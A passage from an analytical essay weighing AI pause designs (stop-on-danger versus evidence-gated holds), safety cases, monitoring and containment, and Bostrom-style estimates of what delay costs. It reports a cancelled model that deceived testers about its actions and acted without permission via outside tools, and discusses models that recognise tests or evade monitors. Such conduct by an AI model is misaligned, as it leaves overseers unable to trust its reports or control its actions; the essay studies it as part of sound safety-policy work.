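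Critics doubted that the trigger would trip well before AI became dangerous. They argued that an AI reliable enough to be a good general assistant is only a small step from one that can run a company, and that copies of it could soon outnumber human experts. The safety margin would have to be so wide that the trigger should arguably have tripped already. They added that better methods could push older, public models past the same threshold during a pause. Supporters of the conditional design replied that regulators could keep testing, tighten the limits and withdraw models, and that better methods would erode an unconditional pause just as surely. This reply seems right, except that regulators cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

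Because treaties take years to negotiate, the critics also wanted a blanket limit on very large models until a system for judging them was in place. They doubted that anyone could write down a clear criterion for too much risk. Supporters of a conditional rule replied that "more powerful than GPT-4" is itself a criterion, and a cruder one, and that governments could start negotiating a conditional rule just as early. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because inspectors will find it harder to locate all the hardware as AI chips spread and states grow more interested, so a government that plans to pause later may no longer be able to. PauseAI cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that when a deadline is uncertain, one should plan for the earliest possible date.

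Much of this dispute depends on how fast abilities grow near the threshold and how well anyone can measure them. One supporter of conditional pauses argued that optimism or pessimism about alignment should make no difference, because all that matters is whether a pause improves on what would otherwise happen. This is a useful correction for anyone who goes straight from "alignment is hard" to "pause now". But expectations about alignment still matter, because a pause can improve little if the launch risk is already close to zero.

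The political half of the case has held up less well. A company gives up nothing when it adopts a conditional pause, but a great deal when the pause is triggered, because by then it has its most valuable model yet. In 2023, supporters could cite Anthropic's new policy as evidence that the idea was catching on, but Anthropic withdrew the pledge two and a half years later. OpenAI gave them better evidence in August 2026, when it stopped some work on a commercially important model, though most of that work restarted within weeks and the company set the terms itself.

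## Stating the rule: pauses that last until there is evidence of safety

A developer can promise to stop if its tests show danger (a stop-on-danger rule), or promise not to continue until its tests show safety (a hold-until-safe rule, also called an evidence-gated pause). Both rules lead to the same decision when the test results are clear. When the results are ambiguous or missing, the developer continues under a stop-on-danger rule but waits under a hold-until-safe rule.

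### The same tests under each rule

Each rule sets a threshold for the developer's estimate of the probability that alignment is hard. Suppose a stop-on-danger developer halts if the estimate rises above 50 percent, and a hold-until-safe developer continues only once it falls below 5 percent. Both start at 25 percent and use the weak test from the earlier example, which systems pass 95 percent of the time when alignment is easy and 90 percent of the time when it is hard. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent, so the stop-on-danger developer continues and the hold-until-safe developer waits. A failure would raise it only to 40 percent, so the stop-on-danger developer would still continue. The hold-until-safe developer would need 35 passes in a row on independent tests to get below 5 percent, and even when alignment is easy, a system would manage that only about one time in six. If systems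 instead passed the test only 20 percent of the time when alignment is hard, two passes would be enough.

| World | Stop on danger | Hold until safe |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Development continues | Development resumes once the developer has collected the evidence |
| Easy to achieve, hard to prove | Development continues | The pause may never end, although the system is safe |
| Openly hard | Development stops when systems fail their tests | The pause lasts until research fixes the problem |
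| Secretly hard but solvable | Development continues into danger | The pause gives research time, if the standard is stricter than the existing tests |
| Secretly hard and resistant to research | Development continues into danger | The pause may never end, which keeps the danger away for as long as it holds |

A hold-until-safe rule protects people only if it requires evidence that a dangerous system could not readily produce, which is the condition in the fourth row. If the rule requires only a pass on today's tests, the pause ends almost as quickly if alignment is secretly hard as it does if alignment is easy.

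A stricter standard creates a different problem, because it would also hold back safe systems. A world where alignment is secretly hard looks much the same to the developer as one where the system is safe but hard to prove safe, so any standard loose enough to release the safe system will release the dangerous one about as often. Because different wording won't solve this, drafters need better tests or an exit condition that a developer can meet without proving that the model is aligned.

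The wording of a pause rule determines who has to provide evidence, and of what. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared leading developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they provide for a halt if the developer's safeguards are insufficient to manage the risks. This can be read as a stop-on-danger rule, under which someone has to show that the safeguards are insufficient, or as a hold-until-safe rule, under which the developer has to show that they are sufficient. The first reading is more convenient for a company under commercial pressure.

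### What goes into a safety case

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems do not pose an unacceptable risk. If a developer has no adequate explanation, the work does not go ahead, even if critics have not found a flaw.

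Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases come from industries where accidents kill people. Each safety case covers a given context, so a developer might have a sound one for running a model in a sealed test environment but none for giving it internet access.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes bringing safety cases forward to the training stage. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed, which makes the argument harder to complete than it is for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. OpenAI therefore does not yet expect the required documentation to be as rigorous as a safety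 case in those industries.

The top claim of such a case might be that continuing a training run for another month will not cause serious harm. Three lines of argument could support this claim, one for each of the three parts of OpenAI's guidelines as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them.

- **Alignment training.** The developer argues that training does not teach misconduct. Staff and AI agents clean the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to get a higher score. The graders cannot see the model's chain of thought, so the model has less reason to disguise it.
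- **Containment.** The developer argues that a misbehaving model could not get out. The evidence comes from attacks on the test environment, using partly trained versions of the model itself, and from similar attacks on every service the model can reach during training.
- **Monitoring.** The developer argues that it would notice misconduct in time. A live system looks for harmful actions, alerts a person on call and can stop the run automatically. Tamper-proof records of what each agent did let investigators reconstruct an incident later.

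OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds that block the run. This guideline is the most directly relevant if alignment is secretly hard. A rise in test recognition is a reason to trust every other result less, and a blocking threshold halts the run when recognition gets too high, even if the model passes every test.

Several senior managers would judge each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The research managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Multiple vetoes help more if the reviewers look for different flaws than if they all rely on the same document and tests. All the named reviewers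 work for the company, and some have a stake in finishing the run.

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a broader system in which a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release to customers. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from the board committee. Early in development, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. The company also considers it irresponsible, for now, to train frontier models with live internet access.

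A developer that has a safe model but cannot prove it can partly solve this problem by arguing that the model is contained. As with the controls on Astra, though, this argument gets weaker as models get better at breaking out. It also doesn't carry over to release, where customers want the model to have access to their files and accounts, so the developer again needs evidence about the model's alignment. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he did not know whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but that fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

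### Consensus as the exit condition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The decision to lift it would therefore depend on the judgement of people outside the companies. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one in the 2023 letter. The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates among the early signatories, along with religious leaders and political figures from left and right.

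This proposal is narrower than most pause proposals because it would still let companies train stronger models that fall short of superintelligence. But its condition for ending the pause, a broad consensus, is much harder to meet than a company safety case. A developer could persuade its own reviewers in a few weeks, whereas a broad consensus has to include scientists who have no stake in the project and some who have publicly argued that it will fail. The wide spread of researchers' risk estimates in the AI Impacts survey suggests that such a consensus is a long way off.

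How well the condition works depends on what persuades scientists. If they rely on test results, they could reach a sincere but wrong consensus in a world where alignment is secretly hard. Requiring an explanation of why a method works could avoid that mistake, but it might delay a safe technology for decades because nobody can supply the explanation. The statement allows either standard. It also doesn't define "broad" or name anyone to decide when the consensus exists, which a law would have to do.

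Public support does not depend on how hard alignment is. It could fall after a scandal over AI and jobs even if the technology is safe, or rise after a run of useful products even if the technology is dangerous. It belongs in the statement because people who would bear the risk should have a say in whether to take it. They currently seem cautious. A poll quoted under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) found that 64 percent wanted proof of safety before anyone develops superhuman AI, while 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. Because the statement requires both scientific agreement and public support, public opinion could prolong the prohibition but could not end it alone.

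### A cancelled release and a delayed training run

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of how it behaved in alignment tests. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive about which actions it had and had not taken. Jain said it was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

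Evidence of danger triggered the halt, which covered the release of one model. The halt had no set length or exit condition because OpenAI dropped that version altogether. The company hoped to produce later versions of GPT-6 by putting the same base model, the network before reinforcement learning, through further reinforcement learning. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused the week before.

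The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can catch some kinds of misalignment and that the company will act on the results. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model if doing so would seriously hurt the company. A model that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a safety concern, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business. A stop-on-danger rule would be harder to follow if customers loved the model and would never notice the problem that the test found.

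Anthropic's delay came closer to a hold-until-safe rule. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The condition for ending the delay was similarly loose. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company said it would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

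Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, many of them from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. For alignment, staff improved the pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks, and began checking, before adopting new training methods, whether they would make models harder to monitor.

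Much of that list concerns preventing model theft, which is worthwhile however hard alignment is but does not make a model pursue the right goals. The alignment work could help with that, and the delay is well timed because changes to pretraining data are best made before pretraining starts. But anyone outside the company would struggle to tell whether the delay achieved anything, because Anthropic did not say what result would count as satisfactory progress.

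Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* extends this objection, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. In October, the company's filing for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. The critic takes this as evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but also that the November announcement repackaged old news. New models still went on sale on 9 November, which limits what Anthropic gave up but is consistent with a pause in training that was never meant to stop sales.

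The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can use the model for alignment, security and other safety research immediately. Amodei called this wait an experiment, and he wants legislation to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

A fixed waiting period gives researchers time to examine a new AI model before it helps build its successor, but it ends on a set day, whatever they have learned. It becomes a hold-until-safe rule only if somebody must approve the model when the time is up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress, where a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by only 126. The total delay is longer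 than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it is still modest because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei does not regard any of this as a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That is a stop-on-danger promise about the whole enterprise. Under it, Anthropic would stop if alignment were openly hard, but in a secretly hard world it would have no reason to change its mind until late. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks small without really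 arguing for it.

His legislative proposals are stricter than that promise. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies. According to Mathur, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they judged the risks unacceptable. They would have to find the danger themselves. Amodei also wants to block models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted by WPXI), and the developer would presumably have to show the improvement. If alignment is secretly hard, a bill with only the first power would do much less than a bill with both.

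Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei badly underestimates how long it would take to meet a sufficient standard. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and he doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, six weeks of preparation can improve security but cannot produce enough evidence to satisfy a serious hold-until-safe rule. Amodei's case depends on safety research moving fast enough for shorter delays to matter.

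Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these limits could move as safety methods improve. It also proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. This second proposal is a hold-until-safe rule. The limit on superintelligence goes further, because evidence of alignment alone would not be enough to proceed. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

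They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, lists several difficulties with the proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

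The evidence needed to pass the first threshold is a better idea. Altman and Brockman want it to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Demonstrating monitorability shows that an unsafe model would probably be caught, though not that the model is safe. This ability to catch unsafe models distinguishes an easy world from one where alignment is easy but hard to prove. A clean record from a monitorable model therefore deserves far more weight. But the demonstration has to include models that are trying to avoid the monitors, because those are the systems that make alignment secretly hard.

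### Passing by trying again

Any exit condition that depends on a test can fail simply because the developer keeps testing until the system passes. Suppose that a system in a secretly hard world has a one-in-five chance of passing each test, independent of the other results. The probability that it passes at least one of five tests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. With ten tests, the probability rises to about 89 percent. Repeated testing therefore makes a pass more likely without making the system any safer, even if nobody cheats.

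Selective reporting then misleads everyone who relies on the result. In the earlier example, systems pass the stronger test 95 percent of the time if alignment is easy, and one pass on a single attempt lowers the estimated probability that alignment is hard from 25 percent to just under 7. If the developer allowed itself up to five attempts and announced only that the system had passed, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent. If the developer also disclosed four failures before the pass, the estimate should rise above 99 percent, because an aligned system would almost never fail that often.

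In practice, developers change the system between attempts. They may fix the fault, or they may unintentionally fit the system to the test, which raises its chance of passing while the danger stays the same. If that chance rises by ten percentage points per attempt, from 20 percent on the first to 60 percent on the fifth, the system has a 93 percent chance of passing at least once.

Rules borrowed from ordinary statistics can deal with most of this:

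- The developer fixes the number of attempts and the pass mark before the first test, and publishes every result, including those of versions it abandons.
- The pass mark applies to the whole series. If a system must pass at least three tests out of five, a dangerous one gets through about 6 percent of the time and an aligned one 99.9 percent of the time. Requiring all five cuts the first figure to 0.03 percent, but it also stops nearly a quarter of aligned systems.
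- If one pass is to remain enough, each test has to be harder. Keeping the overall chance for a dangerous system at one in five over five attempts means that it may pass each test only about 4 percent of the time.
- After a failure, the developer has to identify the cause before trying again, and the next test uses tasks that the developer has never seen.
- Somebody outside the development team counts the attempts. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal could do this if their access extends to failed and abandoned runs.

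These rules are meant for cases like OpenAI's plan to retrain the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra. More reinforcement learning may well remove the deception found in testing. But if OpenAI trained several versions and released the one that scored best, outsiders would need to know how many versions it had trained to interpret the score.

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose instead that one dangerous system in five recognises tests and passes every time, while the other four always fail. The chance of a false pass then stays at 20 percent, whether the developer may retry a failed test or must pass it fifty times. Catching the system that passes would require a test it doesn't recognise.

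## Estimating what a pause costs if alignment is easy

If alignment is easy, a pause removes very little risk, because there was little to begin with. Its cost is then roughly the number of years by which it delays the benefits of advanced AI, multiplied by the cost of a year's delay. That delay can differ from how long a halt is in force. For example, Anthropic's recurring 14-day wait adds up to 37 days in Gould and Bostock's simulation. If one company stops alone, its customers can buy from a competitor, so society loses less time than the company does.

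### How long each design holds up a safe system

If a moratorium has a fixed term, the delay is the length of that term, so the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have caused a six-month delay. Without a fixed term, estimating the delay requires guessing when the parties would lift the moratorium. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

The expected length of a halt triggered by a capability threshold is the chance that a model reaches the threshold, multiplied by how long the halt then lasts. If the threshold lies on the way to advanced AI, that chance is close to 100 percent, because aligned models reach it too. The expected length therefore depends mostly on the condition for ending the halt. OpenAI's halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models lasted two weeks in August 2026, but a halt that waited for an international inspection system could last for years.

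An evidence-gated pause lasts until a safe system passes, so tests that the system wrongly fails make the pause longer. The hold-until-safe developer in the earlier example needs 35 straight passes on the weak test, which a safe system fails one time in 20. Each failure doubles the odds that alignment is hard, and it takes about 13 passes to make up for it. If the developer counts every result, a safe system needs about 110 tests on average, which takes more than two years at one test a week. With the stronger test from the same example, the average wait is just over two weeks. The system is equally safe in both cases, so the extra two years are due to the weaker test.

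The wait can be even longer if alignment is easy to achieve but hard to prove. Suppose each attempt to meet the standard takes three months and a safe system has a 1-in-20 chance of passing each one. The expected wait is then 20 attempts, or five years.

### What a year of delay costs people alive today

The most developed estimate of the yearly loss from a pause comes from Bostrom, who compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by the interests of people alive now. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. If people died at the same rate at every age, that rate would be 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would cut the rate to that of healthy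 people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching now, with a probability *x* that everyone dies, and never launching. Launching gives the average person (1 − *x*) · 1400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40,

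which holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent.

A pause only postpones the launch, so people lose much less than they would if it never happened. If alignment is easy, everyone who survives the wait gets the 1,400 years. A one-year pause carries a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, which reduces a person's expected life by about 35 years, but the person gains the year spent waiting. The net loss is about 34 years, or 2.4 percent of the 1,400. The same calculation applies to longer and shorter pauses.

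| Delay | Chance of dying before the launch, at 2.5 percent a year | Expected years of life lost per person | Deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.29% | 3.9 | 7 million |
| Two years | 4.9% | 66 | 124 million |
| Five years | 11.8% | 160 | 310 million |

Someone who cared only about expected lifespan would accept up to 2.4 percentage points of extra launch risk to avoid the losses from a year's delay.

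The last column of the table uses Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day, which is inconsistent with his yearly death rate of 2.5 percent. The daily count gives about 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The 2.5 percent rate gives the right average lifespan, but real deaths cluster in old age, so far fewer people die in the next few years than a constant rate implies. The death count is therefore the better guide for a short pause, and it lowers the estimated harm of a one-year pause to the equivalent of about 0.7 percentage points of launch risk. The two estimates move closer together for a moratorium of several decades, during which many of today's adults would grow old. At the constant rate, about half of the people alive now would die before the end of a thirty-year moratorium.

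The average also doesn't show who would be harmed most by a pause. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.14 percent chance of dying during a two-year pause, whereas someone with a terminal illness could die during a six-week one. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, delay counts as more harmful.

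### How much the benefits are worth

All these figures assume that aligned superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing. Bostrom also considers a launch that adds only 20 years to the average life, which lowers the acceptable launch risk from 97 to 33 percent. A year's delay would then shorten the average person's expected life by about six months instead of 34 years. The increase in launch risk that would do the same harm as that delay falls less steeply, from 2.4 to 0.8 percentage points, because a failed launch would also take away fewer years.

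Ordinary medicine might deliver some of the benefit anyway. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his conclusions more than most of the parameters he varies. He also considers the possibility that nearly superintelligent systems make the world more dangerous through new weapons or war. If they doubled the death rate, waiting would do roughly twice as much harm.

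The go/no-go model also gives a person's thousandth year of life the same weight as their next year. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, which suggests that they value extra years less the more they have. Bostrom's later models include a mild version of this effect, which would lower the 97 percent limit to about 93 percent. Discounting the future has a larger effect. At 3 percent a year, his medium rate, the limit falls to about 44 percent because years centuries away count for almost nothing.

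*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) shows that curvature has a much larger effect when the benefit is wealth. Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and that each year of use brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction, a number he made up. Another year is worth the risk as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at stake. With these numbers, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption.

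How soon they reach that point depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and they should stop once consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. At γ = 3, they should stop at a total risk of about 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all, because a year of life is already worth too much to justify that risk.

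A second model in the same paper comes closer to Bostrom's, since all the risk falls at the moment of launch. It gives these limits on the acceptable chance of extinction:

| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10 percent a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

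When γ is 2 or more, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. This limit does not apply to the gains from a longer life. Jones explains that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units" because both change a person's chance of being alive.

The same assumptions give the loss from a pause that delays only wealth. At γ = 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum well-being that consumption can provide, so a year without unlimited wealth loses one-seventh of a year at that maximum. Jones's discounting makes the whole future worth 50 years at the maximum, so the loss is equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk, an eighth of Bostrom's figure. The loss is five times as large for someone who lives on a fifth of average American consumption. Anyone who argues that a pause would cause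 a very large loss therefore has to argue that AI would soon extend lives or quickly make poor people much richer.

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Tom Houlden's extension, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), adds pauses to the model. Houlden later found that a coding error had made the program stop at local optima. In the corrected version, a pause is optimal in some cases.

### Whose lives count

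The 97 percent limit has drawn the most criticism, much of it over a footnote in which Bostrom redefines the launch risk as the expected fraction of the population that the launch kills. Under that definition, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people would still raise average life expectancy if the other 3 percent gained 1,400 years each, a deal most people would find monstrous. Critics add that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find a 97 percent chance of extinction even worse, because survivors of a massacre could rebuild.

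Bostrom replied that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy and does not make a 97 percent risk acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology continue, even if the numbers were the same. This is reasonable, but he thereby concedes that expected lifespan cannot settle whether to launch. The objection weakens the estimate of a pause's harm much less when alignment is easy. The launch is then safe, so nobody has to trade some people's deaths for other people's longer lives, and a pause harms those who die waiting whether or not the moral difference he suggested exists.

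Delay looks much less harmful on an impersonal view, which counts everyone who may ever live. If humanity could last for a billion years, a five-year pause would lose one part in 200 million of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing ten million years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely. If alignment is easy, a pause would still be a loss, but a tiny one compared with what is at stake if alignment is hard.

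An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, disputes that a link to extinction sets AI apart from housing, medicine or war as a policy question. Others object that once 10²³ possible people count, the billions alive today barely affect the calculation. But few people hold a strict person-affecting view either. If everyone became infertile tomorrow and otherwise lived happily, no living person would die sooner, but most people would call it a catastrophe. Yet governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future. Most people seem to care about both current and future people, so the cost they would assign to a pause lies somewhere between what the two views imply.

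Jones finds that if people barely discount the future and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This seems to contradict the impersonal case for patience, but it applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. If society can launch later, those generations get their longer lives anyway, and waiting mainly harms the people who die before the launch.

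In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom measures well-being where he should ask people what they want. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent. This is a strong point against launching at high risk. But a long moratorium could also be imposed without people's consent, and many who are old or ill would die waiting for treatments that a safe launch could have brought. People voting on either course would need an honest estimate of the harm each could do.

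Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on his numbers and says any final judgement would have to include other important factors. He left the impersonal analysis for later work, which he admits he may never do. He also doesn't think the models alone support any policy, since nobody can simply choose a launch date. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's remark on the impersonal view a "deniability clause" and argues that Bostrom is responsible for publishing the case for speed first. If alignment is easy, the more practical limits on estimating a pause's cost are two assumptions already in Bostrom's numbers, a constant death rate and a cure for ageing.

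### What the company that pauses pays

Anthropic's six-week delay offers some evidence of a pause's commercial cost. Mathur reports that the staff Anthropic is moving to safety work include some of its senior technical leaders. Their security and alignment work is valuable in itself, so only part of their time counts as a loss. The larger loss is to the company's lead. According to WPXI, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay would halve its lead.

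Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. This is evidence that not every safety delay frightens shareholders. It does not show that the delay cost the company nothing, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay, Amodei published his proposals for regulating the whole industry on the day of the announcement, and a newly listed company's share price can swing for many reasons.

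Some costs continue after a pause ends. OpenAI, for instance, would have to keep paying for the monitoring it extended in August. Customers also lose services, and Gan's model includes an estimate of this loss.

An estimator should not simply add a company's lost revenue to the estimate of lives lost. If customers move to a competitor, the company loses money but society gets nearly the same services. If every company stops, society loses those services, but Bostrom's figures already account for later cures. The estimator should also add the other harms on Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong, which include a recession, rules that slow useful applications without improving safety, and longer exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

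### The cost of a pause that finds nothing

A pause, or a failed call for one, can also make a later pause harder to get. Bostrom writes that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to stop when stopping would help. He adds that if people call for a pause and are ignored, and no catastrophe follows, they may be discredited the next time they raise the alarm.

The credibility lost through a fruitless pause can do more harm than the delay itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 25 percent chance the world will need another pause later, and that the later pause would lower launch risk by ten percentage points. If a fruitless pause today cuts the chance of getting the later one from 60 to 40 percent, it raises expected launch risk by 0.25 × 0.20 × 10, or half a percentage point. Even at Bostrom's high rate, a six-week delay is only as bad as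 adding about 0.3 points of launch risk. A two-year pause is as bad as adding nearly 5 points at the same rate, so the loss of credibility would add relatively little to the harm.

If alignment stays easy as models improve, a loss of credibility does little harm, because nobody needs a later pause on alignment grounds. It does more harm if alignment is secretly hard, because researchers would find nothing during an early pause in that case too, and the public could wrongly conclude that the worry was unfounded. A developer who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that alignment is hard should therefore say in advance that researchers will find nothing during most pauses, and that this is no reason to refuse the next one.

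The designs differ in what the delay produces. A moratorium that requires no particular research may end with no result. A capability-triggered halt at least responds to an ability that evaluators have measured, and an evidence-gated pause ends with a test result. Anthropic had no specific concern that prompted its delay, but the delay did produce a long list of security fixes.

So far, failed calls for a pause seem to do less damage than Bostrom fears. The labs ignored the 2023 letter, and no catastrophe followed. Yet the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which asks for much more, has about four times as many signatures. AI became far more capable in between, which may have won over more people than the failed call put off. The effect of an actual pause on public patience is harder to judge, because the pauses of 2026 were short and stopped only part of each company's work. Bostrom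 also acknowledges that an unsuccessful campaign might do some good, for instance by making safety research funding look like a moderate compromise.

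## Estimating what a pause buys if the difficulty is hidden

If alignment is secretly hard, a pause makes the eventual launch safer only if research during the pause succeeds. Estimating the benefit of a pause therefore mostly means estimating how productive that research would be.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

The simplest model of this trade-off treats the survival of humanity as the only goal. While humanity waits, it faces other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, with a combined yearly hazard of λ. An aligned superintelligence would remove those threats for good, and a misaligned one would kill everyone. If research lowers the launch risk at a rate of r a year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it launches once that risk has fallen to

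λ / (λ + r).

Suppose the other threats carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, and research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year. Humanity should then wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that would take about 38 years.

The acceptable risk at launch depends on whose survival counts. A government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch an AI at a risk of about 9 percent. A new safety method that cut the risk to 5 percent could therefore prompt a launch that made sense for the government but came too early for humanity.

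Bostrom replaces humanity's survival with the expected lifespan of people alive now. His formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other symbols have these meanings:

- t* is the best delay in years;
- p₀ is the launch risk today;
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025;
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400 or about 0.0007;
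- r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

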